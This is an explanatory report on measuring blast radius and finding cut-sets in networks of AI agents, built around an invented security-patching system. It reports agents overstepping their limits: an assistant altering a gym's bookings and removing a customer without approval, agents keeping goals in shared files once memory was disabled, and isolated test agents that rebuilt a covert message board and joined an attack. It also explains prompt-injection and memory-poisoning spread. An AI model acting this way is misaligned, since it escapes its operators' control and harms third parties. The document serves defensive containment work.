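# Blast radius and cut-sets in networks of communicating AI agents

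## Networks of AI agents and how a fault passes between them

The blast radius of an AI agent is everything the agent can affect, directly or through other agents, once its outputs can no longer be trusted. A cut-set is a set of agents or connections whose removal leaves no route from that agent to a given harmful action, such as a fraudulent payment or a faulty software release. Both ideas treat a group of agents as a network in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first agent's output can change what the second does. They matter because checking each agent separately can miss a fault that passes between agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such groups, describes attacker-written text that passes through honest specialist agents until it reaches a privileged tool.

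### Agents, and why operators join them

An *agent* is a language model with instructions, and usually tools and memory, that acts in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes these steps as a loop in which the model plans how to move the task forward, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions (a web search, an edit to a file, a payment) and turns the results into text the model can read.

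Many faults enter at that last step. Web pages, stored notes and other agents' messages all reach the model as text, alongside the operator's instructions, and the model has to tell instructions apart from material to work on. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model does this unreliably, later safeguards start from a weak position.

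Operators use more than one agent mostly because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks reach that limit. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which a lead agent divides the task among subagents, each of which works in its own text window and returns a short result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, searches large codebases this way. Operators also join agents so that one can check another's work, or so that several can work in parallel. In Anthropic's internal test of its own system on research questions, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The test used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced, and the advantage was greatest on questions that split easily into parallel searches.

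Deliberate networks of agents are still less common than the amount of research on them might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few organisations outside software development were connecting agents on purpose. Where a customer-service system did chain agents together, often only one was active at a time. They also found agents that worked for different people in the same organisation and interacted through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so an organisation can have a network of agents without planning to build one.

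### Messages and shared stores

A *channel* is any way in which one agent's output can affect another agent. Some channels carry messages, which the system delivers from one agent to another either directly or through a router that forwards each message to the agents subscribed to its topic. Other channels use a *shared store*, meaning memory, a file, a repository or a database. One agent writes to the store and another reads from it, and the writer does not choose who reads an entry or when.

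Messages alone can carry a fault a long way. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that Cohen and colleagues built against email assistants. The malicious text makes each recipient's assistant send a copy to that person's contacts, without anyone having to click on anything. More often, the text changes along the way because agents summarise and rephrase what they pass on. Yang and colleagues observe that a chain may become unsafe even when every exchange in it is valid, because a summary can omit the origin of a claim, which a later agent needs to judge it. A filter that searches for the attacker's original words may also find no match by the third agent.

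Stores can make a fault persist. Yang and colleagues distinguish message transfer from what they call state propagation, in which stored information can bring an influence back after the original interaction has ended. If an operator shuts down a faulty agent, its notes remain in the store. The contamination can also renew itself. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes a loop in which agents copy false material from a shared knowledge base into their own memories, then use their legitimate write access to add more false material to it. If an operator cleans only the knowledge base or only the memories, the uncleaned one can contaminate the other again.

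The definition of a channel is deliberately wide because agents do not keep to the channels their designer intended. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that shared networks and application state can connect agents even in tests with no explicit link between them. The survey of memory security reports experiments in which agents stored goals for a later agent to pursue. After the experimenters disabled the dedicated memory, some of these agents kept storing goals in shared files.

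### An example network

A small invented network illustrates these terms from here on. A software company runs six agents that respond to security flaws in the outside code its product depends on. On a schedule, the web reader W collects warnings from public web pages, reports them to the planner P and saves notes in a shared memory M. P gives work to the analyst A, which finds out which customers a flaw affects and writes to them, and to the coder C, which writes a repair. The reviewer V checks the repair and passes it to the deployer D, which installs it. The network acts on the outside world at two points: the production system X, which customers use, and outbound mail Y.

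| Edge | Channel or tool | What passes along it |
|---|---|---|
| W→P | message | summary of new warnings |
| P→A | message | request to find affected customers |
| P→C | message | request for a repair |
| C→V | message | proposed repair |
| V→D | message | approved repair |
| D→X | tool | installation on the production system |
| A→Y | tool | email to customers |
| W→M | store, writing | notes on the pages read |
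| A→M | store, writing | findings about customers |
| M→A | store, reading | W's notes and A's earlier findings |
| M→C | store, reading | technical details for the repair |

Mathematically, this is a *directed graph*, which consists of a set of *nodes* and a set of *edges*, where each edge is an ordered pair (u, v) that points from u to v. The example has nine nodes (six agents, one store and two points of outside action) and eleven edges. Each edge is an *influence edge*, meaning that what u produces can change what v does. It points in the direction of influence, regardless of which side makes the request. When C looks something up, C sends the query, but the edge runs M→C because the memory's content changes what C writes.

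An edge means only that one agent can influence another, and leaves open how often it does. Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether a connection contributed to a particular failure by removing it and seeing whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. If the failure persists largely unchanged, it did not need the connection. That result applies to one failure under one set of conditions, and a different message along the same connection might still do harm.

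A *path* is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next. W→M→C is a path, so W can affect C even though W never sends C a message. Direction matters. V's output can reach X through D, but no path leads from V to Y, so a fault in the reviewer cannot alter the company's email unless the graph omits a channel. A path can also return to its starting node. A writes its findings to M and later reads them back, so it may mistake a guess it saved last week for an established fact.

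A *sink* is a point at which the network acts on the outside world, here X and Y. (Mathematicians often use the word for any node that no edge leaves. X and Y fit that description too, but here they count as sinks because they affect the outside world.) Sinks deserve separate treatment because their effects may be impossible to undo. The company can delete a bad note from M, but it may not be able to retrieve an email from a customer's inbox.

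Researchers draw the graph in different ways. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stopping the spread of malicious content, uses agents as nodes and directed message channels as edges, and treats memory as part of each agent. Drawn this way, the example would lose M and its four edges, and P would look like the only way out of W. The example also simplifies checking, since V either passes a repair on or drops it. Anthropic describes checking agents that send rejected work back with comments, which would add an edge V→C.

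### Attacked, mistaken and misbehaving agents

In this report, a *compromised agent* is one whose outputs can no longer be trusted, whether because of an attack, an error or its own misbehaviour. This is broader than the ordinary security usage, which usually implies an intruder.

An attacked agent produces the output an attacker wants. A common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. W is the obvious target in the example because it reads pages that strangers write. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting points for an attacker, who may control outside content such as those pages, be an authorised user, control one of the agents, or control a shared component such as M. An attacker who controls M does not need to get past W.

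An agent can make a mistake without any adversary causing it. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes how these spread along chains of agents and enter their collective memory, which later decisions rely on.

A misbehaving agent pursues its task in a way that its operator would not accept. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. The guidance also covers agents that give false information or conceal what they are doing. In August 2026 ABC News reported a small real case, which the Australian Signals Directorate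 (2026) then linked to its earlier warning. An AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse.

The three cases look the same to someone tracing how far a fault can reach. Suppose M contains a note that wrongly gives 4.2 as the safe version of some library. An attacker may have planted the claim on a page that W read, W may have misread the page, or W may have skipped the page and invented an answer to finish its queue sooner. In each case C reads the same note through the same edge, M→C, and may build the wrong version into the repair. Whether an influence edge exists depends on what one node's output can do to another, not on why the output is bad.

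A fault can also begin as an error and become an attack as it spreads, which makes the two cases hard to separate. One hypothetical scenario in the directorate's guidance starts with a small configuration error in how planning, retrieval and execution agents hand work to one another. The agents replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Partial failures then lead to hallucinated outputs, which other agents accept as true. Under these conditions, an agent selects a malicious tool whose output compromises a second agent.

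Some causes make a fault more likely to spread than others. An attacker can word a message so that it survives each hand-off, whereas an honest error isn't designed to spread, and a check may catch it. Reach analysis ignores these probabilities and gives an outer limit on how far a fault from any cause can spread, provided that the graph contains all the channels. It also needs a compromised agent to start from, and some failures have none. Yang and colleagues cite work in which harmless fragments of instructions became harmful when combined, and in which truthful reports steered a group towards a false belief.

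Once a fault has spread, a defence has to deal with more than the agent where it began. Zhou and colleagues separate *attack agents*, which the attacker controls, from *infected agents*, which were sound at first but came to repeat the attack's false or harmful output. They tested one defence that dealt only with attack agents and another that dealt with both groups. After three rounds of conversation, the attack's success rate was higher under the narrower defence, by 11% when the attack worked through memory and by 30% when it worked through tools. In the example, if W has already misled P, disconnecting W does not fix P, which is now compromised too and has its own edges to A and C.

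The term "blast radius" comes from explosives, where it means the distance within which a detonation does damage. Cloud engineers borrowed it for the harm that a breach of one component can do to the rest of an application. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, which describes how to run experiments on live systems, includes the instruction "Minimize Blast Radius". The Australian Signals Directorate applies the term to AI agents, advising operators to isolate and segment them "to limit blast radius of agent failure scenarios".

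The company in the example cannot vet every page on the public web, so it has to plan for W taking in something false or hostile. It needs to know what W can affect if compromised, and what it must block to protect X and Y.

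## What to draw as a node and what to draw as an edge

Whether an agent appears able to reach production may depend solely on what the graph counts as a node and what it counts as an edge. For example, the same software can be drawn as two graphs that differ in what the analyst A can reach. If the graph has only agents, sinks, messages and tool calls, A has one outgoing edge, to outbound mail Y, so a compromised A can reach only Y. If the graph also includes the shared memory M as a node, A has a second outgoing edge, to M, and the path continues from M through C, V and D to X. A compromised A can then reach M, C, V, D, X and Y.

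### Stores and replies

The message-only graph misses influence that passes through a store without any message between the writer and the reader. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in attacks on agent memory. An agent writes an item, the system later promotes it to shared memory, and another agent retrieves it in a later round. The paper records each operation as a link whose ends may be agents or stores, and the resulting path need not follow the message edges.

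Drawing M as a node keeps the number of edges down when many agents share a store. With 30 writers and 30 readers, it takes 60 edges, whereas drawing an edge from each writer straight to each reader takes 900. Direct edges (here W→A, W→C, A→C and A→A) would let the agents reach the same agents and sinks, but they leave no place for an attacker who starts in M. They also merge writing and reading, which an operator can check separately. Those separate checks seem to matter. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, a defence that checked memory items at every stage, from writing to reuse by other agents, had a mean success rate of 88.4%, against 65.0% when it applied the same risk scoring only at retrieval. Both versions adjusted themselves using the benchmark's reference answers, which a company running real agents would rarely have.

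If only one agent can read and write a memory, and an attacker can't write to it directly, the memory doesn't need its own node. It can be drawn as part of the agent, which is how Zhou and colleagues treat memory.

A request that gets a reply needs two edges, because the request can change what the second agent does and the reply can change what the first does next. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) similarly builds a call that returns an answer out of two one-way signals, and each side needs permission to signal the other. In the example, A never reports back to P. If it did, the edge A→P would let a compromised A reach P, C, V, D and X even in the message-only graph. Reading an ordinary file takes one edge, since reading leaves the file unchanged. A store that ranks its entries by how often agents look them up needs two, because each lookup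 can change what the next reader sees.

### Credentials and delegation

Agents can also affect the same systems by sharing a credential, such as a password or an access token. Suppose the company gives A and D one service account, K, which can both send email and install software. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a system for containing faults among running agents, draws each credential as a hub with edges to every target it opens. Here the edges are A→K, D→K, K→X and K→Y. A already had a path to X through M, but the new path A→K→X avoids the reviewer V. The account also lets D send email, so V, which had no path to Y, now has one through D and K. There is no edge K→D, because A's use of the account does not by itself change what D does.

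Delegation adds edges too. When P gives C a task, the wording can change what C does, and the edge P→C covers that. If P also lends C its right to send email, perhaps so that C can ask an outside developer about a library, the graph needs an edge C→Y for as long as C holds that right. An agent may also gain a right indirectly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that cannot delete a backup itself but can get it deleted through a service that issues or delegates credentials. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) draws such credential derivations as a graph and looks for the services reachable from a compromised credential.

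Some designs keep authority in a separate graph. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) ties each request to the chain of delegation behind it, so that an agent cannot silently combine permissions from unrelated chains. An incident outside that chain does not automatically affect the agent's authority within it. Influence is harder to confine, because if an agent reads a false note while working under one chain and keeps it in memory, the note can still affect what the agent does under another. Zhan and colleagues record delegation as an edge from a parent task to its child, but they trace contamination only along the data that tasks read and from one turn of a conversation to the next.

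A graph of only credentials and tools would miss persuasion. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, models a compromised agent that can also talk its peers into harmful actions. In the model, once persuasion alone can sustain an outbreak, dividing up the technical connections no longer limits the outbreak. This is a reason to draw both kinds of edge, but the paper's numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how strong either kind is in practice.

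### Influence and disclosure

The arrows that help an operator trace how bad output spreads can also help show whether a secret can get out. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) defines information as flowing from one class to another whenever information in the first affects the value of information in the second. Her model has storage objects, processes that move information between them, and a rule stating which classes of information may flow into which. The rule has to be transitive, so if information may flow from class 1 to class 2 and from class 2 to class 3, it may also flow from class 1 to class 3. Otherwise, information could reach class 3 through two allowed steps even though the rule forbids the direct flow. Most access controls of the time checked each access separately and ignored the paths that the permissions formed together.

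Denning also showed that information can flow to a variable even when the program doesn't write to it. Suppose b starts at 5 and a program sets b to 0 only if a is 0. If b is still 5 afterwards, an observer learns that a was not 0. The edge V→D can work the same way. When V drops a repair, it sends nothing and the flaw stays in X. A compromised V can therefore harm X by withholding good repairs, and a record of delivered messages would not show it.

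Secrecy and integrity forbid different flows. The Bell–LaPadula model protects secrecy by letting information move only to places at least as secret as its source. Biba's model protects integrity by preventing information from a less trusted source from changing anything more trusted. Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes that the two models are mathematically equivalent, because swapping "top" and "bottom" turns one into the other.

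A system still needs separate labels for trust and secrecy. The MITRE report describes a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs read it, but logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read the database but almost no one should be able to change it, and no single security level achieves both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies the same separation to AI agents by giving data both labels.

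In the example, an influence analysis might start at W and follow the edges to X and Y. A disclosure analysis would start at the customer findings that A saves in M. A customer's name could travel along the path M→C→V→D→X and end up in a comment in the product's code. The disclosure analysis would also need exits that the influence analysis doesn't. When W sends requests to websites, outsiders learn which addresses it requested, so those websites would become nodes. The customer findings cannot leave that way because no path leads from M to W.

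### Extra edges and missing edges

Often nobody knows for certain whether one component can influence another. Let E be the set of edges that can carry influence, and Ê the set of edges in the drawing. The drawing *over-approximates* the network if Ê contains all of E and possibly more. It *under-approximates* the network if Ê lacks an edge in E. The same drawing can have extra edges in one place and missing edges in another.

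A drawing can support the claim that an agent cannot reach a sink only if no edge is missing. If the drawing includes every real edge (E ⊆ Ê), every real path also appears in it, so when the drawing has no path from V to Y, neither does the network. A single missing edge invalidates this inference. Suppose D writes a log of installed versions to M, but the person drawing the graph forgot that edge. In the drawing, D reaches only X. With D→M added, D also reaches M, A, C, V and Y, and V can affect customers' email through the path V→D→M→A→Y.

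Extra edges can add paths that don't exist in the network, so an over-approximation can show only that A *might* reach X. A graph with an edge between every two nodes misses nothing, but it is useless because every agent appears to reach everything.

Some over-approximation is unavoidable with agents. The path A→M→C→V assumes that whatever C reads can affect whatever C writes, though a particular repair may have nothing to do with A's findings. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet determine which of a language model's inputs shaped a given output, so the output has to carry the labels of all of them. Zhan and colleagues' software treats whole tasks the same way, attributing a task's output to everything the task received unless the task declares which inputs it used.

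Biba encountered the drawback of this assumption long before language models existed. Under his *low-water mark* policy, a program with integrity level l(s) that reads an item with level l(o) drops to min(l(s), l(o)), and afterwards it can write only to items at or below its new level. Information from a low-level item therefore can never reach a higher-level one, however many programs and stores lie between them. If public web pages have level 0 and everything in the example has level 1, W falls to 0 when it reads a page, so it cannot write to M. If the company lowers M to 0 to allow the notes, C falls to 0 when it reads a note and can no longer hand a repair to V, because the policy also stops a program from calling a program above its own level. The MITRE report calls this "rather disagreeable behavior", and a program can regain its level only by being restarted.

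One of Biba's other policies avoids the problem by letting programs read anything without losing their level. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, this assumes that a program processes its inputs correctly whatever they contain. Applying the policy to the example would mean deleting the edge M→C, which is hard to justify for an agent that may follow an instruction hidden in a note.

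A better way to remove an edge is to separate the components in software. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a pattern in which one model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second reads that text but has no tools. The graph can then show two nodes instead of one, and untrusted text no longer leads straight to a tool. The company could similarly split M into M₁ for W's notes and M₂ for A's findings. If A can write only to M₂ and C can read only from M₁, a compromised A reaches just M₂ and Y.

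The second drawing of M is valid only if software enforces those permissions. Instructing C to ignore A's findings is not enough. The search that chooses notes for C must also exclude M₂, because entries in M₂ can affect which notes it chooses. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) finds that a system tracking this influence would have to label each selected record with every writer to the shared memory. *MAP-Graph* (2026) works at a finer level, storing an owner, a visibility setting and source references with each entry. This helps an operator trace a record's origin, but it does not stop one entry from affecting another's ranking.

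### Declared channels and used channels

The declared graph, which comes from the system's configuration, is the easiest to obtain. *MESA* (2026), which covers how to decide which channels most need protection, notes that the configuration lists only the possible communications. Routing and the agents' behaviour determine which messages affect the result. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the edges active during a run as a changing graph, separate from the agents' fairly stable roles.

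Logs from one run are poor evidence of what can spread in the next. Suppose last month's logs show that C never opened any of A's findings. A graph of the channels used that month then has no path from A to C, but C still has permission to read the findings and may do so tomorrow. Logs are better evidence of what did spread, though they cover only the channels that someone thought to record.

The declared graph can also be too small. Zhan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents legitimately shared credentials for a software package repository, and they used it as a message board. A monitoring system raised an alert, but nobody recognised its importance, and the tests continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had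 built another board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A graph of the intended connections would have had no edges between these agents. Any repository that several agents can read from and write to is a shared store, whatever its purpose, and emptying it does not remove the edges while the agents still have access.

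An inventory of channels therefore has to start from what agents can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens and services that will act for the agent. It warns that a list of the tools named in the prompt will miss authority that comes from the agent's surroundings. The edges below represent the channels in this inventory, with messages, stores and outside text added.

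| What to list | Edges to draw |
|---|---|
| Messages, including replies and error reports | sender→receiver, once for each direction |
| Stores and files, with everyone who can write or read | writer→store, store→reader |
| Tools and network routes | agent→tool or address, and back if the agent reads the response |
| Credentials and delegated tokens | holder→credential→each permitted target |
| Services that issue credentials or act on request | requester→service→everything the service can do |
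| Outside text, such as web pages and incoming mail | source→each agent that reads it |

Even a careful inventory will miss some hidden channels. Denning explicitly left out signals that a process sends by changing the load on the system.

Operators can also narrow the gap by making unlisted channels unusable. In Zhan and colleagues' system, agents never hold the credentials for devices or for the message service. They send data and actions through a program on each host, which checks permissions and records what passes through. If nothing can bypass that program, its records cover every channel in use. The design depends on the program, the operating system and the message service being sound, and it targets faults and misbehaviour that do not adapt to evade the checks.

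## Measures of how far a compromised agent reaches

Once the company has a graph that includes every channel, it can list everything a compromised agent might affect. The *reachable set* of a node u, written R(u), contains every other node that can be reached by a path from u. This set is the basic form of the blast radius.

### Reach and distance

*Breadth-first search* is the standard way to compute R(u). The search starts with a queue containing only u. At each step it removes the node at the front, follows every edge leaving that node, and adds any node it has not reached before to the back. When the queue is empty, R(u) consists of every node reached except u. The search reaches all nodes one edge away before any two edges away, so it also gives each node's *distance*, the number of edges on the shortest path from u.

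| Distance from W | Nodes | Edges that lead to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, M | W→P, W→M |
| 2 | A, C | P→A, P→C |
| 3 | Y, V | A→Y, C→V |
| 4 | D | V→D |
| 5 | X | D→X |

The other three edges (A→M, M→A and M→C) lead to nodes that the search has already visited, so it does not cycle endlessly between A and M. W can reach all eight other nodes. Its *hop radius*, the distance to the farthest of them, is 5.

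Each node joins the queue at most once, and the search follows each edge at most once. The running time is therefore O(n + m), where n is the number of nodes (here 9) and m is the number of edges (here 11). Repeating the search from each of n agents takes O(n(n + m)) time, as Parisel (2026) notes in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. Finding the edges can take longer than searching them. In Parisel's model, where each agent can take up to k actions, finding the edges takes up to n(n − 1)k² comparisons.

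Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, define blast radius solely as the reachable set. Under their scheme for financial institutions, an agent that fails validation may not run, and neither may anything downstream of it. In a simulated inventory of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. That number follows directly from the graph and the blocking rule, so the simulation tests the rule but does not show how far real faults spread.

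### Harm at the sinks

Counting nodes gives a note in M the same importance as the production system. To correct this, the company can assign each sink s a harm weight h(s) and look only at the sinks in R(u). There are two obvious ways to combine the weights:

H_sum(u) = the sum of h(s) over all sinks s in R(u)

H_max(u) = the largest h(s) among those sinks

If a bad installation on X would cause 10 units of damage and a bad email through Y would cause 4, the measures have the following values.

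| Start | Nodes reached | Hop radius | H_sum | H_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 8 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| P | 7 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| A | 6 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| M (store) | 6 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| V | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The *worst-case radius* is the highest value over all starting agents. With H_sum, it is 14, the value for W, P and A. With H_max, it is 10, the value for all six agents, so the company can use H_max to judge how bad a single harmful action could be but not to choose which agent to protect first. H_sum is better if one incident could cause both harms, though it overstates the total harm if the second would add little to the first.

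A worst case may start from an agent that almost never fails. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* adds up weights over reachable services in the same way, but multiplies the total for each compromise by the probability of that compromise and uses the worst single compromise only as a diagnostic. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) averages over every pair of starting point and target, counting each machine as reaching itself. If faults in the example crossed every edge with certainty, that average would be 42 out of 81 pairs, or 52%. The average does not show that a fault in W, the agent that reads strangers' web pages, would reach everything.

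Someone also has to choose the weights. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool's provider can mark it as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the marks are only advisory, so a company can't safely take its weights from them. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner score each agent's potential impact from 1 to 10 and require a chief risk officer or delegate to countersign. On their scale, 1 means looking up information and 10 means writing to a trading or credit-decision system without human confirmation.

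### Where the measures disagree

Suppose the company adds a reporting agent B, which sends figures to 20 office screens, and a payment tool Z, which D uses to buy software licences. B reaches 20 nodes, more than twice as many as W, so it ranks first by number of nodes reached. But if nobody acts on what the screens show, B can't do any harm and ranks last by that measure. W can reach the payment tool, but the tool is five edges away, so someone who looked only at each agent's immediate neighbours would miss the connection.

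Without these additions, D has the smallest reach and the smallest hop radius of any agent, but the only node it reaches is X. A short path can be especially dangerous when it ends in an irreversible action. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, gives the example of cryptocurrency transfers, which can cause immediate and permanent losses. An agent with such a tool can cause these losses without influencing any other agent, so blocking messages between agents would not prevent them.

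Reversibility can also change the ranking, even when the graph stays the same. If the company can undo a bad installation within minutes, the harm at X might fall from 10 to 3. The email weight stays at 4 because nobody can unsend the message. A and D were tied before, but H_max is now 4 for A and 3 for D.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents recognise risk, scores harm intensity, scale and dependency separately. A single number would hide which of these factors produced it. Leaked credentials have the same harm intensity whether one person or a thousand receive them, but the scale differs. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, scores high on dependency because so much relies on it, even when a brief restart barely affects it.

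### When a hop limit is a real bound

A hop radius of 5 describes the shape of the graph. It doesn't mean that a fault weakens after two or three edges, or that anything will stop it after five.

Some researchers ignore distant nodes, based on evidence from their own setting. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, which estimates the side effects of automated repairs to online services. GuardedAct counts only services within three hops, because less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study occurred farther away. The same cut-off applied to W would leave out D at distance 4 and X at distance 5. A false version number can reach production unchanged, though slowdowns may fade as they pass between services.

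A hop limit works only if software enforces it. The company could place a *gate* on every channel, a check outside the model that can block a message or action regardless of the model's output. Each piece of text would carry a counter. The gate would add one each time the text crossed an edge and block any crossing that would take the counter above the limit.

The counter must also carry over when an agent rewrites what it has read. When W's note reaches C through M, its counter is 2. C then writes a repair, which is new text. If the repair's counter starts at zero, the limit fails at the first agent that rephrases what it reads. The repair's counter must start from the highest counter among everything C has read, because starting from the lowest would let one new instruction from the operator reset the count.

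With these rules and a limit of 3, W cannot influence D or X, but it can still affect customers' email because Y is three edges away. A limit of 2 protects both sinks, but it also stops the company from repairing anything in response to a web warning, since genuine and false warnings must cross the same five edges to reach X. A hop limit is therefore useful only where harmful paths are longer than the paths needed for legitimate work.

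Expiry dates have a similar weakness. Suppose W's notes disappear from M after an hour. If A copies a false claim from a note into its own findings before then, the claim outlives the note unless the copy inherits the original deadline. An inherited deadline limits how long the claim lasts but not how far it spreads, since a fast network could carry it to X well within the hour.

A distance limit does little to restrict the number of nodes within reach unless each node can directly influence only a limited number of others. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* imposes both limits on chains of credentials. If each holder can pass credentials to at most Δ services, and a chain has at most h steps, one issuer's credentials can reach no more than Δ + Δ² + … + Δʰ services. With two steps, the maximum is 12 services if each holder can have three recipients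 and 110 if each can have ten.

### Competing definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what "blast radius" measures. In *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, Shi, Du and colleagues describe versions based on network connections, meaning and data flow, and another that counts the resources a subject can access in a permission graph. They treat the difficulty of undoing an action as a separate risk.

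Nagaraj and Lee use "blast radius" to mean exposure, such as the number of records or dollars within an agent's scope. They estimate expected harm as probability × severity × blast radius, so the radius itself doesn't include how badly an action would damage what it touches. *Bounded Agents* (2026) counts the resources that an agent's permissions and remaining risk budget allow it to use, which omits harm through a peer with wider permissions. Zhan and colleagues look at the outside actions that follow when agents consume faulty output during a run, which omits actions that the same fault could have caused in a different run.

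Parisel defines blast radius as a distance between two actions. His model arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0 and smaller units below it. If two actions use different resources, and D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, their distance is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Actions that cross larger organisational boundaries are therefore farther apart. The paper's worked example has F = 1.75 throughout these pairs:

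| Pair of resources | Smallest unit containing both | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions and a requested release | Finance Controls, depth 3 | 0.0137 |
| Wire transfers and signing authorisations | Finance, depth 2 | 0.0547 |
| Wire transfers and a software release manifest | Operations, depth 1 | 0.21875 |
| Audit evidence and a legal hold | whole company, depth 0 | 0.875 |

An agent's *effective autonomy* consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach, and its effective radius is the largest distance between any two of those actions. In the example, one agent writes wire transfers and signing authorisations, which gives it a radius of 0.0547. It can influence a second agent, which reads the authorisations and the release manifest, so the first agent's effective radius rises to 0.21875, still below the example's limit of 0.5.

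A separate test for collusion flags the pair anyway, because the first agent's approval can give the second access to the manifest, and the first can also influence what the second does. The test also flags the reverse arrangement, in which an agent requesting access can influence the agent that approves it. A third rule flags influence paths between areas the company has decided to keep apart. The test doesn't require evidence that agents are conspiring, since it flags permissions that would be dangerous if agents cooperated or if one of them were compromised.

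Parisel acknowledges that the distance ignores what an action does. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero because both use the same resource. His other checks might still flag the deletion.

Parisel's way of drawing edges creates a bigger problem for anyone tracing faults. The model keeps an edge from one agent to another only if they have a way to meet, such as a resource that one writes and the other reads, and if something the first can write is at least a threshold distance from something the second can read. The example sets this threshold at 0.21875. Suppose W can write only to M and C can read only from M. The distance is zero, so the model deletes the edge through which a false note reaches the coder. Setting the threshold to zero would keep such edges, but Parisel excludes them intentionally and leaves these local exchanges to ordinary access controls. His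 measure is useful for finding authority that spans distant parts of a company, but a low score is not evidence that a fault cannot spread.

*CARI* (2026) defines blast radius as the share of potential victims that an attack compromises. In its experiment, ten coding agents, each belonging to a different developer, connected to one malicious service, and this was repeated 15 times for each model. On average, the service compromised 84.7% of agents running GPT-5.4-mini, 98.0% of those running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.7% of those running Codestral-2508. Every agent contacted the service directly, so these percentages cover only the first hop and leave out anything the compromised agents could then do to others. The service also used ten different attacks, so the percentages don't show how many agents a single malicious message would compromise.

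*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, describes DamageFlow, a benchmark that measures the damage agents do to simulated email, document, code and tool-registry systems. The agents face hidden instructions, malicious tools and attacks that pass from one agent to another. DamageFlow compares the state of each system before and after a run, so an agent that deletes files gets no credit for claiming to have refused. Its Blast Radius Score combines the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effects spread and the effort needed to recover.

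In a pilot with 80 scenarios, 20% of attacks succeeded against each of two agents, but the agents' damage scores differed by a factor of 89. Attack success rate alone would have made them look equally safe. The factor depends on how the benchmark weights its four components, so it doesn't mean one agent would cost a company 89 times as much. The score also covers only damage that occurred in the tests, so an agent could score zero and still have a path to a payment tool that none of the 80 scenarios used.

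## Cut-sets that separate a compromised agent from harmful actions

Once the company knows that W can reach both X and Y, it needs a cut-set to determine what to block. An *edge cut* blocks channels and leaves every agent running, while a *node cut* stops agents or stores, which removes all of their edges. A node cut can't include W or the sinks, because otherwise switching off production would always count as protecting it.

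The company could also switch off W once someone notices that it is compromised. A cut is useful before anyone notices, and it lets W keep reading pages that the company cannot vet.

In the message-only graph, every path from W to the sinks X and Y goes through the planner P, so the node cut {P} protects both sinks. The full graph also has paths through M to A and C, so blocking P alone protects neither sink.

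With M included, the smallest node cuts have two members: {P, M}, {A, C}, {A, V} and {A, D}. Every path to Y goes through A, and W can reach A only through P or M, so protecting Y means stopping either A or both P and M. Stopping P and M also protects X. Stopping A leaves the paths to X that run through C, V and D, so the company also has to stop one of those three.

The smallest edge cuts also have two members. The company can block W→P and W→M, or it can block A→Y together with any one of C→V, V→D and D→X.

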